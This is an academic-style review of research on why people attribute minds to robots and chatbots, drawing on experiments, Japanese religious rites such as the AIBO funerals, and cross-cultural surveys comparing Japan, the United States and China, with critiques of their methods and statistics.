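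Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested whether kindness has the same effect. They randomly assigned 129 adults in Japan to read one of four stories about a relative's humanlike housework robot, which had broken down. In one story the reader repaired the robot, and in another the reader moved it to the next room. In the other two, the relative repaired or moved it while the reader watched.

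Readers who imagined repairing HK-12 rated it more capable of feeling pleasure than readers who imagined moving it. When the relative did the repair, it made no difference. The robot worked again in both repair stories, so the effect came from something about being the helper, not from a working robot seeming more capable than a broken one. Imagining the repair also made readers more reluctant to throw HK-12 away, but not more reluctant to hit it with a bat.

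The result is suggestive but narrow. The main measure was a single question about pleasure, and when Tanibe and colleagues averaged all the questions about experience, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The participants were mostly about twenty and were acquaintances of the researchers and their assistants. They answered right after reading a story that took most of them about half a minute, so the effect may not have lasted the day. Someone who owns a robot and changes its battery every month may respond quite differently by the tenth time.

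### Adults who use chatbots

Chatbot users are now the adults with the most practice at treating a machine as company. Colombatto and Fleming's survey *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024) found that people who used chatbots more tended to attribute more consciousness to them, though this correlation does not establish that conversation changed their judgment.

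But the same pattern could appear even if using chatbots changed nobody's mind. Suppose 40 of 100 people already suspect that chatbots have some inner life. If half of those 40 use a chatbot every day, and a quarter of the other 60 do, then 20 of the 35 daily users (57 per cent) suspect an inner life, compared with 20 of the 65 people who use it less (31 per cent). A survey would show a link between use and belief, but only because people who already suspected an inner life were more likely to use a chatbot every day.

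Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, removed that choice by randomly assigning 183 American adults to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The analysis covers the 155 who finished, 78 of them in the chatbot group. Participants sent screenshots as proof that they had done the task, and on average did it more than six days a week.

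The study mainly tested whether chatbots affect people's social lives, and it found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. It cannot show whether three weeks of chatting raised mind attribution, because the researchers measured anthropomorphism of Replika on days 7, 14 and 21 but not on day 1, before participants had used it. The control group rated word games instead, and some people attributed mental states even to these, perhaps because they saw the game as an opponent. A moderate score for a chatbot may therefore partly reflect a willingness to agree that something has mental states, whatever it is.

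On day 1 of the study, before they knew their task, participants rated how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company. Those who wanted these more tended to anthropomorphise Replika more later (a correlation of 0.40), but loneliness had almost no correlation with anthropomorphism (0.03). The first result fits the three-factor theory, but under that theory lonely people should also anthropomorphise more. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the wish to connect matters more than the lack of connection, since people who have been lonely for a long time may become wary of company.

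In an exploratory analysis, people who believed on day 1 that AI has agency later anthropomorphised Replika more. They had not chosen Replika, so believers seeking out chatbots cannot explain this result. If such people also use chatbots more when free to choose, that alone could produce some of the link that Colombatto and Fleming found.

People who already use companion apps also seem to carry their views over to new chatbots. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 of them talk to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. How participants saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one. The two sets of views differed at first but began to converge from the third week. People may need a few conversations to build a relationship before they reach their usual view, or they may have repeated the answers they had given to the same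 questions about their companion. Every participant already used a companion app, so the study can't show how someone first comes to see a mind in one.

Some researchers have started to simulate the users instead. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had language models play people with various characteristics in conversation with an assistant. Simulated users described as anxious about attachment attributed more of a mind to the assistant, whereas the assistant's social style barely mattered. But the results changed with the model that played the user, so they may reflect how models portray anxious people more than how anxious people respond. Yan and colleagues write that it is still unknown how such attributions arise in conversation. A study planned in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would measure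 how the mental states people attribute to AI change over repeated encounters.

### Whether explanation lowers attribution and company raises it

The evidence is mixed on whether learning how machines work makes people attribute less of a mind to them, and whether treating machines as company makes people attribute more. The remote-control experiments fit the first idea and the repair stories fit the second, but other findings fit less well. In Bernstein's study, children with more experience of robot books, toys and exhibits attributed more intelligence to machines. The children in Kühne and colleagues' study met a social robot repeatedly and anthropomorphised it less by the end than at the start.

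A child who talks to a robot every week is both keeping it company and finding out what it can't do, so "experience" mixes the two. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) partly separates them. Participants chatted with an AI companion called Day for a month, and the researchers then revealed its inner workings to them in stages during an interview. The explanation therefore had to compete with whatever impressions participants had already formed, as explanations usually must outside the laboratory.

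The content of the explanation probably also matters. In Somanader and colleagues' experiment, children learned from the buttons that a person was deciding what Sparky did, which gave them little reason to believe the robot was thinking. Learning how a robot plans its own route might instead lead children to attribute more agency to it, because they would know that it plans. They would not necessarily see it as more able to feel.

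Some of the reasons given by children in Bernstein's study support the same conclusion. When she asked why they thought the humanoid robot was not alive, they most often said that someone had made it. But when she asked others how they knew it could think, four of the 33 said it was built that way, and another four said a person controls it.

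## The claim that Shinto and Buddhist traditions shape Japanese attitudes to robots

According to a popular argument, Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow even manufactured things to have a spirit, so Japanese people are less likely than the American children in Bernstein's study to think that a robot cannot be alive because someone made it. Supporters of this argument use it to explain why Japanese people seem to welcome robots that Europeans and Americans find threatening.

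In an often-cited 2006 version of this claim, the religion scholar Robert Geraci wrote that Japanese people enjoy having robots around partly because in Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, the world is full of sacred beings called kami, and that robots share in this sacredness. In *Millennial Monsters*, published the same year, the anthropologist Anne Allison described an "animist unconscious" in Japan, fed partly by folklore and religion, that fills toys, gadgets and cartoon characters with life. She called this "techno-animism". The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson wrote in 2010 that robots are living things within the Shinto universe. Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, quotes all three to criticise them. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, writes that Kaplan and Kitano also explain Japanese attitudes this way.

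Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023) offer a psychological argument for this idea in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*. They suggest that early societies in East and West were probably animist, but that their traditions diverged over the last 3,000 years. Buddhism and Shinto continued to emphasise that humans coexist with other spirits and forces, while Western thought came to treat humans as exceptional, as in the medieval "great chain of being", which placed humans above rocks, plants and animals and below God. People who draw a sharp line around humanity will tend to see machines as outsiders, whom people generally treat less favourably. If they also think humans belong at the top, a clever machine may threaten their sense of being special as well as their jobs.

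The claim has two parts, that animism makes Japanese people warmer towards robots and that anthropocentrism makes Westerners colder. Either could be true without the other. Yam and colleagues accept that societies have become more secular, but argue that old ways of life can outlast the conditions that produced them. They cite research in China in which people from rice-farming and wheat-farming regions still differ in how they think. They acknowledge that most of the mechanisms they propose are untested.

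### Kami and Buddha-nature

Kami are gods or spirits that take form in natural things such as rivers, trees and mountains. Robertson extends this idea to dolls, cars and robots. The argument depends on that extension, because someone could revere the kami of a mountain without thinking that machines are sacred.

Some Buddhist teaching applies more directly to manufactured objects. Buddha-nature is the potential to become enlightened, and Japanese thinkers such as Kūkai (774–835) and Dōgen (1200–1253) are associated with the doctrine that grasses and trees have it. Kretschmer (2000), in *Mortuary Rites for Inanimate Objects*, notes that people commonly take the doctrine to include all inanimate objects, although Indian Buddhists do not seem to have thought even plants could achieve enlightenment. In *The Buddha in the Robot*, the Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have Buddha-nature.

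But having Buddha-nature is not the same as having a mind in the psychologists' sense. If mountains and rivers have it, the fact that a robot has it is no reason to think the robot remembers anything or feels pain. A Buddhist could agree with Mori and still answer "no" to all 25 questions on the Milan questionnaire. Kami raise a similar problem, since a sacred force present in a robot need not be the robot's own thoughts or feelings. If people are asked only whether robots have a spirit, their answers could therefore differ widely between countries for reasons that have little to do with whether they think robots have minds.

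### Rites for needles and dolls

Supporters of the religious explanation often point to memorial rites called kuyō. People in Japan hold these for the dead, for pets and for worn-out objects, including chopsticks, clocks, shoes, scissors and semiconductors. In the rite for needles, usually held on 8 February or 8 December, people who sew bring their old needles to a temple or shrine and stick them into tofu or another soft food so that the needles' last task is easy. They also pray to sew safely and more skilfully.

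Kretschmer gives two reasons to doubt that these rites put the doctrine of Buddha-nature into practice. There is no proof that anyone held such rites before the Edo period, which began around 1600, although Buddhists had been discussing the doctrine for centuries. And people who attend the rites today do not give the doctrine as their reason. She adds that rites for plants are extremely rare, although it is easier to argue that a plant is sentient than that a needle is. As far as she knows, every object that receives a rite is man-made. She suggests that people are moved by the human effort invested in the object. The painter Tanomura Chikuden (1777–1835), for example, put up a memorial to his brushes, which he saw as extensions of himself.

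Japanese ethnographers tend to give an animist explanation instead. On their account, people have a latent fear that an object has a spirit, which might take offence and curse them if they threw the object away carelessly. This is much closer to attributing a mind, because a spirit that takes offence has feelings and can act on them. The chief priest of Awashima Kada Shrine, which receives about 300,000 dolls a year, has said that people come to dispose of dolls that might bring evil on them.

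Participants often say they want to thank the object. Trade associations founded some of the newer rites, partly for publicity and to strengthen ties among their members. In 1968, several associations of opticians and frame and lens makers put up a monument to eyeglasses in a Tokyo park. The rites also let people get rid of things they find hard to throw out. In *Things that Believe*, Gygi (2018) argues that memorial rites for dolls give people a sense of closure because they have done the right thing, without addressing what they believe about dolls. Someone who is unsure whether a doll has a spirit can hand it to a priest without settling the question.

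### A funeral for robot dogs

Sony sold a robot dog called AIBO from 1999 to 2006 and stopped repairing it in 2014. A former Sony employee, Norimatsu Nobuyuki, founded A-FUN to repair the robots with parts from other AIBOs, which its staff called "organ donors". He asked a Buddhist priest, Ōi Bungen, to hold a memorial service before A-FUN took the robots apart, to help owners who found it hard to give them up. According to National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs*, the first service, in 2015, was for 17 robots, and the total had reached about 800 by April 2018.

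*Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno, 2021) describes the service of April 2018, which White attended. About fifty people watched, more of them A-FUN employees than owners. The 109 robots stood in rows on an altar covered in white linen. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra, a central text of his Nichiren school of Buddhism, to comfort the robots' spirits. He then moved along the rows with prayer beads to release the spirits from their mechanical bodies, and read a prayer dedicating the merit of the service to them. At the end, a small humanoid robot called Palro recited a sutra. A-FUN's staff then packed the robots into boxes and sent them off to be used for spare parts.

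In the prayer, which he had written himself, Ōi discusses the invention of dynamite and the mathematician Norbert Wiener's theory of control and communication in machines, and denies that animate and inanimate objects differ. He ends with the most religious words in the ceremony, a hope that the participants' feelings will reach AIBO "and the spirit seemingly within the machine". White and Katsuno explain that "seemingly" translates a Japanese phrase that leaves open whether AIBO has a spirit.

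Ōi told the anthropologists that he had learned as a student of Buddhism that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have Buddha-nature, but had not understood it until he encountered AIBO, and then by feeling rather than thinking. When they asked what about the robot had helped him, he smiled and answered, "Divine mercy." He also understood AIBO as a simulation of life.

Others gave different answers. A priest named Ukai, who had also attended the services, said he believed objects such as robots, cars, guitars and sewing needles have a spirit. Matsunaga, a technology consultant who was with him, agreed, but later said he believed this because he wanted to. Deccan Chronicle's *Japanese now have funerals for robotic pet dogs* quotes an owner who emailed a repairer on her AIBO's behalf to ask whether it had no choice but to die because it could not walk. She said she had never thought there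 was a limit to its life.

### Belief, gratitude, grief and play

A person can perform every step of the service without believing that AIBO has a mind. An owner may miss a robot that greeted her for fifteen years and want to mark its end. She may be grateful to it, as a tailor may be grateful to a needle. She may enjoy the strangeness of a robot reciting a sutra for other robots. The email written for the AIBO that could not walk might express a belief that the robot was suffering, or might be an affectionate way to ask for a repair.

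White and Katsuno think play is central. Ōi joked throughout their conversations and cited the historian Johan Huizinga, who argued that culture grows out of play. While the anthropologists kept trying to learn whether he thought AIBO was alive or artificial, he enjoyed leaving both possibilities open. White and Katsuno conclude that this playfulness goes beyond acting as if AIBO were alive, because it broadens what people are willing to treat as living. If they are right, belief and pretence may be no easier to tell apart in adults than in children, and some adults may have no settled belief that a questionnaire could measure.

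The anthropologist Kubo Akinori also studied owners outside the ceremony, spending time with those who met to share software and clothes for their robots. At one meeting, an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, looked around and pushed its head through. An engineer might have blamed a sensor, but the owner put it down to a mischievous and reckless personality. Kubo found that owners thought there was something enigmatic about AIBO but did not consider it alive. In Gygi's account of these events, people attributed a personality to AIBO when it did something they had not asked for. This fits the three-factor theory, in which unpredictable things prompt people to look for a mind. This explanation doesn't require Shinto, and Gygi mentions that Western drivers also see malice in a car that breaks down.

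Sony's engineers encouraged this response. They wanted AIBO to have a "sense of life", so they designed it to pass through four stages of development, learn from its owner, and occasionally be nasty. Part of its apparent personality therefore came from product design, which could influence buyers in any country.

Liking a robot also doesn't require attributing a mind to it. Gygi reports that a disabled visitor to a Japanese event cried with joy because ASUNA, a lifelike android, kept looking steadily at them. The visitor usually worried about what people were thinking when they stared or looked away, but knew that ASUNA had no hidden thoughts. A Japanese friend of Gygi's found a troupe of Nao robots cuter than children or animals because the robots had no ego. Both people responded warmly partly because they thought the robots lacked some feature of a mind. If such reactions are common, Japanese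 people could accept robots more readily than Americans do while attributing less of a mind to them.

### Astro Boy, exhibitions and the robot nation

Japanese people have also grown up with friendly fictional robots. Astro Boy, a child robot who fights evil, first appeared after the Second World War, and Doraemon is a robotic cat who lives with a family and helps their son out of trouble. Western stories have more often included machines like the assassin in *The Terminator*. These stories could lead children to expect different things of robots, even if religion had no influence.

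Yam and colleagues include both these stories and direct contact with robots in their exposure explanation. They expect familiarity to make people more comfortable with machines, though they accept that it can also reveal the machines' failures. They think animist beliefs probably helped to produce the friendly characters, so they do not treat popular culture and religion as rival explanations. On this view, Shinto still affects people who never visit a shrine, partly through characters such as Astro Boy.

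Earlier images of robots are a problem for this reply. Šabanović, drawing on the work of Kenji Ito, writes that popular images in 1930s Japan showed threatening robots arriving from abroad. The state was promoting a form of Shinto centred on the emperor at the time, so if Shinto makes people see robots as natural companions, it should have done so then. A defender could answer that people feared these robots because they were foreign, or that magazine pictures are a poor guide to what people thought. Even so, the change after the war suggests that an ancient tradition alone does not explain Japanese attitudes to robots.

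Government and industry had reasons to promote friendly robots. Japan's population is ageing and shrinking, and the state has long supported social robots to make up for a shortage of workers. At the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, which over 22 million people visited, about a hundred robots gave directions, cleaned and looked after children. They reflected the industry ministry's plan to make "partner robots" a source of economic growth. At the entrance to the Robot Pavilion, the organisers displayed mechanical dolls from the Edo period as the ancestors of modern robots. According to Šabanović, these dolls had become relatively obscure until the 1960s, when they resurfaced as evidence against the charge that Japanese technology depended on foreign inventions. She calls the connection an invented tradition, a recent idea presented as an ancient one.

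Roboticists make similar connections. PARO, a therapeutic robot in the shape of a baby seal, comes with a birth certificate modelled on a Japanese family register, and its designer described its manufacture as a continuation of local craft traditions. The researchers Šabanović interviewed usually brought up culture without being asked. They knew she was comparing Japan with the United States, and she acknowledges that her speaking English may have prompted them to explain what was Japanese about their work. But their publications and other conversations showed the same interest, so her presence does not fully explain it.

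An invented tradition can still change people's attitudes. A child who hears at an exhibition that the Japanese have always loved robots may come to like robots for that reason. Culture would then explain part of the difference between countries, but through recent teaching and advertising.

### The charge of exoticism

Gygi objects that much of the writing on techno-animism describes what foreign scholars think Japanese people believe. He traces one example, a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery, from a 1993 magazine article to Geraci's paper, then to a 2013 article by Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok. They presented the robot as part of a Shinto worldview, although the magazine had called it a Buddhist monk machine. The people responsible for the robot explained to a journalist that it never forgot an anniversary and cost the customer nothing.

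Gygi also doubts that an ancient animist Shinto ever existed in the form this argument requires. Very little is known about early Shinto, and he traces the image of a peaceful nature religion largely to Japanese intellectuals writing between the 1970s and the 1990s. He thinks the idea has political uses too, because care robots are easier to present as preferable to foreign nurses if robots are seen as belonging naturally in Japan.

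He finds further evidence in Geraci's own paper. Japanese factories widely held consecration ceremonies for robots in the early 1980s, but dropped them as the number of robots grew. Geraci wrote that this "animism" disappeared once the machines were no longer new. A defender might reply that workers can stop holding a ceremony without changing their minds about robots, but that would also mean the ceremonies were never good evidence of what workers thought.

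Jensen and Blok tried to discuss shrines, rites and robots without making claims about what anyone privately believed. They used the term "cosmogram" for a material thing that gives a society a shared model of the world. Gygi replies that their techno-animism is still a belief about other people's beliefs. Robertson's position is more complicated than the passage Gygi criticises suggests, because she has also written about how gender and nationalism shape the way roboticists present animism.

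Gygi accepts that robots and other objects can come to seem alive in Japan. He argues that people there distinguish animate from inanimate things much as others do, but have a long history of techniques for making objects seem animate. For example, priests consecrate a statue of the Buddha in an "eye-opening" ceremony, after which worshippers regard the Buddha as really present in it but still do not expect it to move. According to legend, a statue stepped down from its altar in 1082 and walked with a priest called Eikan, who was so astonished that he stopped. His surprise suggests that he did not think statues were ordinarily alive.

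White and Katsuno agree that scholars should not attribute animism to Japanese culture as a whole, but they worry that scholars who criticise this generalisation can explain away the attachment people feel to their robots. They describe sensing life in a machine as a skill that people learn and practise. This shifts the argument from what is distinctively Japanese to what particular people have done with particular machines.

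### From fieldwork to a test

Ethnographers can learn things a questionnaire would miss, such as that the prayer for AIBO leaves open whether the robot has a spirit, or that Matsunaga believes in spirits because he wants to. But they cannot tell from a few conversations how many people share these views. *Remembering AIBO* reports that 150,000 of the robots were sold, so the roughly 800 that had received a funeral by April 2018 were about one in 190. Owners who sent their robots to Ōi were probably unusually attached to them, and Ōi is an unusual priest.

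Fieldwork in one country also cannot show that religion causes the difference between countries. None of these studies tested how American owners would respond to the same service. Discover's *Robot Funerals Reflect Our Humanity* suggests that the funerals reflect human psychology in general as well as Japanese culture. Even when religion and robots clearly meet, robots may influence religious understanding rather than the reverse. By his own account, AIBO helped Ōi understand the doctrine that everything has Buddha-nature; he did not welcome the robot because of a prior understanding of that doctrine.

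Researchers can test the religious explanation by asking people in Japan and elsewhere about animism and about robots. If the explanation is right, Japanese people should score higher on animism, and within each country, people who score higher should attribute more of a mind to robots. Animism should then account for at least part of the gap between countries. For example, suppose Japanese people rate a robot's mind one point higher than Americans do and score half a point higher on animism. If each extra point of animism goes with a rating 0.8 points higher among people in the same country, animism would account for 0.4 points of the gap (0.5 × 0.8), and something else would have to explain the other 0.6.

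The result depends on how researchers measure animism. In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues asked people in Japan and the United States how far they agreed with statements such as that handmade objects acquire part of their maker's soul. They left out questions about divinity in nature because these were too closely tied to Shinto. This made the comparison fairer to Americans, but it also removed the questions closest to what Geraci and Robertson meant. They then combined the remaining answers with a questionnaire on anthropomorphism, a different concept, and related the combined measure to moral care for robots, not to mind attribution.

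If Japanese people do not score higher on animism, then stronger animism cannot explain why they judge robots differently. Animism might still affect those judgments more in Japan than elsewhere, perhaps because Japanese people more often hear robots described in animist terms. To test that separate claim, researchers would have to compare how strongly animism correlates with judgments of robots in each country.

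## Surveys and experiments comparing Japan with other countries

Surveys do not consistently show that Japanese people like robots more than people elsewhere do. Castelo and Sarvary (2022) review mixed earlier findings in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*. In a small six-country survey that Bartneck and colleagues published in 2005, Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots, Mexicans the most negative, and Japanese people were in between. Another survey found more negative feelings about humanoid robots in Britain than in Japan. But Australians who met a very humanlike android found it more likeable than Japanese people did. In 2008 Nomura and colleagues studied something closer to mind attribution and found that Japanese participants were more likely than Koreans or Americans to assume that robots have autonomy and emotions.

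All of these surveys recorded considered answers, but *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) also used implicit measures, in which people sort pictures and words as fast as they can. People usually sort faster when the same key stands for two things they already associate. The participants were faculty members at a Japanese and an American university. Both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and both associated weapons more with robots than with humans, although the Americans had said that people were more threatening. Ikari and colleagues note that the Japanese participants rated robots as warmer. The two faculties therefore differed in what they said about robots, while their fast associations were much alike. These tests don't measure mind attribution, but they suggest that national differences in survey answers may not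 reflect differences in underlying associations.

Early studies probably disagreed partly because of who took part. Vasudevan (2008), in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes toward Robots*, points out that earlier researchers often questioned visitors to robot exhibitions, who had chosen to go and see robots. Lim, Rooksby and Cross (2020), in *Social Robots on a Global Stage*, reviewed two decades of research and found that the methods varied widely and the samples were often too small. If two countries differ by 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), a study with thirty people from each has about a one in five chance of detecting the difference. Several such studies could easily disagree even if the true difference were the same in each.

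The researchers also asked about different things. A difference in liking, comfort or moral care fits the claim that animism makes Japanese people warmer towards robots, but testing the claim requires evidence about animism and mind attribution.

### Comfort with humanlike robots

Castelo and Sarvary ran three online experiments with American and Japanese adults. In the first, each participant saw a picture of one of three home robots: Jibo, which hardly looks human; Kuri, which looks slightly human; or Nadine, an android that a roboticist designed to look like herself. Participants said how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel with the robot, and the researchers reversed the answers to give a comfort score from 0 to 10. In the second experiment, some participants saw a photograph of the roboticist, labelled either as a human or as a robot.

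| Average comfort from 0 to 10 | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| First experiment: Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| First experiment: Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| Second experiment: the roboticist, labelled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| Second experiment: Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| Second experiment: the roboticist, labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| Second experiment: Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |

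In the first experiment, Americans were more comfortable than Japanese participants with the two machine-like robots, but the difference for Nadine was not reliable. The Japanese participants answered in English, so they may have been unusually cosmopolitan or missed nuances. In the second experiment, Japanese participants answered in Japanese and were reliably more comfortable than Americans with Nadine and with the roboticist labelled as a robot.

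The most informative comparison changed the label but kept the same photograph. Calling the woman a robot lowered comfort by 3.7 points among Americans and by 1.7 among Japanese participants. The larger drop among Americans fits the other half of the explanation, that anthropocentrism makes Westerners colder towards robots.

The third experiment measured mind attribution more directly. Participants first rated to what extent robots have a mind, a soul and consciousness, on 11-point scales from "not at all" to "completely". They then saw Pepper, a humanoid robot used in customer service. Half read that Pepper could understand and express emotions, and half read that it could not.

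| Average rating from 0 to 10 | Americans | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Robots have a mind | 2.25 | 2.97 |
| Robots have a soul | 0.71 | 2.93 |
| Robots have consciousness | 1.38 | 3.24 |
| Comfort with Pepper, without emotions | 6.78 | 5.02 |
| Comfort with Pepper, with emotions | 5.86 | 5.64 |

Japanese participants gave higher ratings on the first three questions, but both groups' averages were well below the middle of the scale, so the typical Japanese participant did not say that robots have minds. The gap between the groups was three times as large for soul as for mind.

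Telling people that the robot Pepper had emotions made Americans less comfortable with it and Japanese participants more comfortable. Japanese participants were still no more comfortable than Americans with the emotional Pepper, and were much less comfortable with the unemotional one. In this experiment, Japanese participants attributed more of a mind to robots than Americans did, but were less comfortable with Pepper overall.

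Castelo and Sarvary suggest that Japanese people are more comfortable with humanlike robots because they see robots as more lifelike. In the second experiment, people who rated robots as more lifelike were more comfortable with them. But the difference between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for these ratings, so the ratings explain at most part of it. In the third experiment, people's comfort with the emotional Pepper correlated with their attribution of mind, soul and consciousness somewhat more strongly in Japan (0.25) than in the United States (0.08). With about a hundred people in each group, a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

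The Japanese participants in the second experiment were also lonelier than the Americans and had seen robots less often in the media. Neither loneliness nor exposure predicted comfort once the other measures were included.

### Moral care in a larger sample

The largest of these comparisons, by Ikari and colleagues, examined moral care for robots using answers from 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan, aged 19 to 60. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and read thirteen short descriptions of mistreatment, such as somebody repeatedly firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods or telling a robot that it is too ugly to stand at an entrance. They rated each act from completely acceptable to completely unacceptable.

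Japanese participants objected more than Americans, by 0.54 standard deviations. If answers in both countries were normally distributed with equal spread, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more than a randomly chosen American about 65 per cent of the time. However, the two countries did not reliably differ in anthropomorphism or in animistic habits, such as feeling pity for an old possession when throwing it away.

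Ikari and colleagues then examined which people within each country cared more about robots. Each number below is the change in moral care, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in that measure, with the other measures held constant.

| Link with moral care for robots | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Animistic habits and anthropomorphism, combined | −0.07 | 0.19 |
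| Concern for other people's misfortunes | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Experience of robots and robot media | −0.14 | −0.08 |

In both Japan and the United States, people who placed humans above everything else cared less about robots, and the link was much stronger among Americans. The manuscript's main text omits the minus sign from the Japanese figure for anthropocentrism, but the appendix shows that the link was negative. Animism predicted more care in Japan and slightly less in the United States.

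Ikari and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that anthropocentrism is the main driver of the difference between the countries. In their combined regression, the coefficient for country is almost exactly zero, although the raw gap is about half a standard deviation. This suggests that they rescaled both countries' answers to the same average before running the regression. Such a regression only compares people within each country, so it cannot explain why one country cares more than the other.

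We can use the published averages to estimate how much anthropocentrism contributes to the 0.52 gap in moral care. Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on anthropocentrism. At the American rate of 0.22, that difference would account for about 0.07 (0.34 × 0.22), or roughly a seventh of the gap. At the Japanese rate of 0.06, it would account for about 4 per cent. Animism accounts for almost none of the gap at either rate, because the two countries' average animism scores were almost the same.

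Patterns among individuals can be misleading when used to predict differences between countries. In both Japan and the United States, people who reported more concern for others objected more to mistreating robots. Americans reported much more of this concern than Japanese participants did, which by itself should have made Americans care more about robots. Japanese participants nevertheless showed more moral care for robots, so other influences must outweigh this difference.

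The results also fit poorly with the idea that Japanese people care more because they are used to robots. Reported exposure to robots did not differ between the countries, and in both, people who reported more exposure cared less. Ikari and colleagues suggest that Japanese participants may have underestimated their exposure because they do not think of characters like Doraemon as robots. Such underestimation could hide a difference in exposure, but it would not obviously explain why people with more exposure cared less.

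### Chatbots, and students born in Canada or abroad

If Japanese or East Asian traditions encourage people to see minds in objects generally, the effect should extend to chatbots. Researchers in Canada asked 675 university students of East Asian or European descent how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a friend or a stranger. Both groups strongly preferred the friend. Both also preferred the stranger to the chatbot, but this preference was much weaker among students of East Asian descent (0.23 standard deviations) than among those of European descent (0.99).

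Among the students of East Asian descent, those born in Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot less than those born abroad did. The difference was small (0.25 standard deviations), but the two groups have similar ancestry and grew up in different places, which suggests that at least some of the difference between cultures is learned and can change within a generation.

The comparison has several limits. Families who moved to Canada before their children were born may differ in other ways from families who moved later and from the families of students who came alone to study. Some students born abroad may have been born in other Western countries. The question was about enjoyment, so the result does not show that growing up in Canada makes people attribute less of a mind to chatbots.

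The two groups of students did not reliably differ in animism. Students of East Asian descent scored higher on anthropomorphism, but this did not reliably explain why they were keener on chatbots. The researchers then analyzed one question from the scale separately, which asked to what extent the average robot has consciousness. Answers to it explained a small part of the difference in enthusiasm for chatbots.

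The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference in expected enjoyment between the two groups was accounted for by beliefs about robot consciousness. Of the total difference of 0.55, these beliefs accounted for 0.06, or about 11 per cent. The researchers chose this question after seeing the data.

For their second study, the researchers registered their predictions in advance and wrote a new scale for anthropomorphism of technology. They analysed answers from 360 adults in the United States, 310 in Japan and 314 in China, all given in the participants' own languages. The Chinese and Japanese participants scored higher than the Americans on the new scale, on general anthropomorphism and on animism. As predicted, anthropomorphism of technology partly accounted for the Chinese and Japanese participants' greater interest in talking to a chatbot, even when the researchers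 added animism, general anthropomorphism and exposure to technology to the analysis. Chinese participants reported the most exposure, but Japanese and American participants did not reliably differ, so exposure could not explain the difference between those two countries.

Japanese and Chinese participants reacted differently when they read about someone else becoming attached to a chatbot. Chinese participants approved of this about as much as they approved of the same person becoming attached to a human. Americans approved of attachment to the chatbot 0.60 standard deviations less than attachment to a human, and the size of this drop did not reliably differ between American and Japanese participants. Japanese participants were more unnerved than Americans by the conversation they read, whether it was with a chatbot or a human.

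The results from China are hard to explain by Shinto. The Chinese participants scored highest on animism and on both kinds of anthropomorphism, and they were the most favourable to chatbots. Yam and colleagues' broader argument about Eastern traditions can accommodate these results because it includes Buddhism. The researchers also mention a more recent influence, the Chinese social chatbot Xiaoice, which has had more than 600 million registered users since 2014. People in China may be favourable to social chatbots because so many of them have used one.

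The mediation analysis cannot settle this because the researchers measured everything at the same time. They acknowledge that using chatbots may also lead people to see technology as humanlike, and that the two could reinforce each other.

### Mind, soul and *kokoro*

Comparisons of mind attribution across countries also depend on whether participants understand the question in the same way. Ikari and colleagues translated "mind" as *kokoro*, "soul" as *tamashii* and "consciousness" as *ishiki* in the Japanese version of their questionnaire. These are reasonable translations, but *kokoro* is also the ordinary word for the heart in the emotional sense. It covers both "heart" and "mind" as Weisman and colleagues used those terms for American adults. A Japanese participant asked about a computer's *kokoro* may think first of emotion, while an American asked about its "mind" may think first of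 memory or planning.

The English questionnaire asks how far the average computer has "a mind of its own", a phrase English speakers also use for objects that are hard to control, such as a faulty shopping trolley. Someone could agree because computers are unpredictable, without meaning that they think. The Japanese version translates the phrase literally and probably loses this idiomatic meaning. If the Americans in Castelo and Sarvary's third experiment were thinking of the idiom, that might partly explain why they rated robots higher for mind than for soul or consciousness.

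"Soul" is even harder to compare. Sixty-two per cent of the Americans in Ikari and colleagues' sample were Christian, and many Christians understand the soul as an immortal part of a human being, so saying that a robot has one would be close to heresy. The Japanese animism scale, by contrast, measures belief that handmade objects, mementos and old clothes carry part of the soul of the person who made or used them. A robot could have a soul in this sense because an engineer worked hard on it, even if it cannot feel anything. The large gap in answers about the soul may therefore have little to do with whether people attribute minds to robots.

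For their second experiment, Castelo and Sarvary had one translator put the questions into Japanese and another translate them back into English. This catches mistakes, but it does not show when a correct translation has different associations. Spatola and colleagues raise the same concern in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, using the Godspeed questionnaire as an example. Castelo and Sarvary used part of this questionnaire to measure how lifelike robots seemed. It asks people to place a robot between opposites such as "artificial" and "lifelike", but what counts as artificial, and how far that is from lifelike, may vary with a person's worldview.

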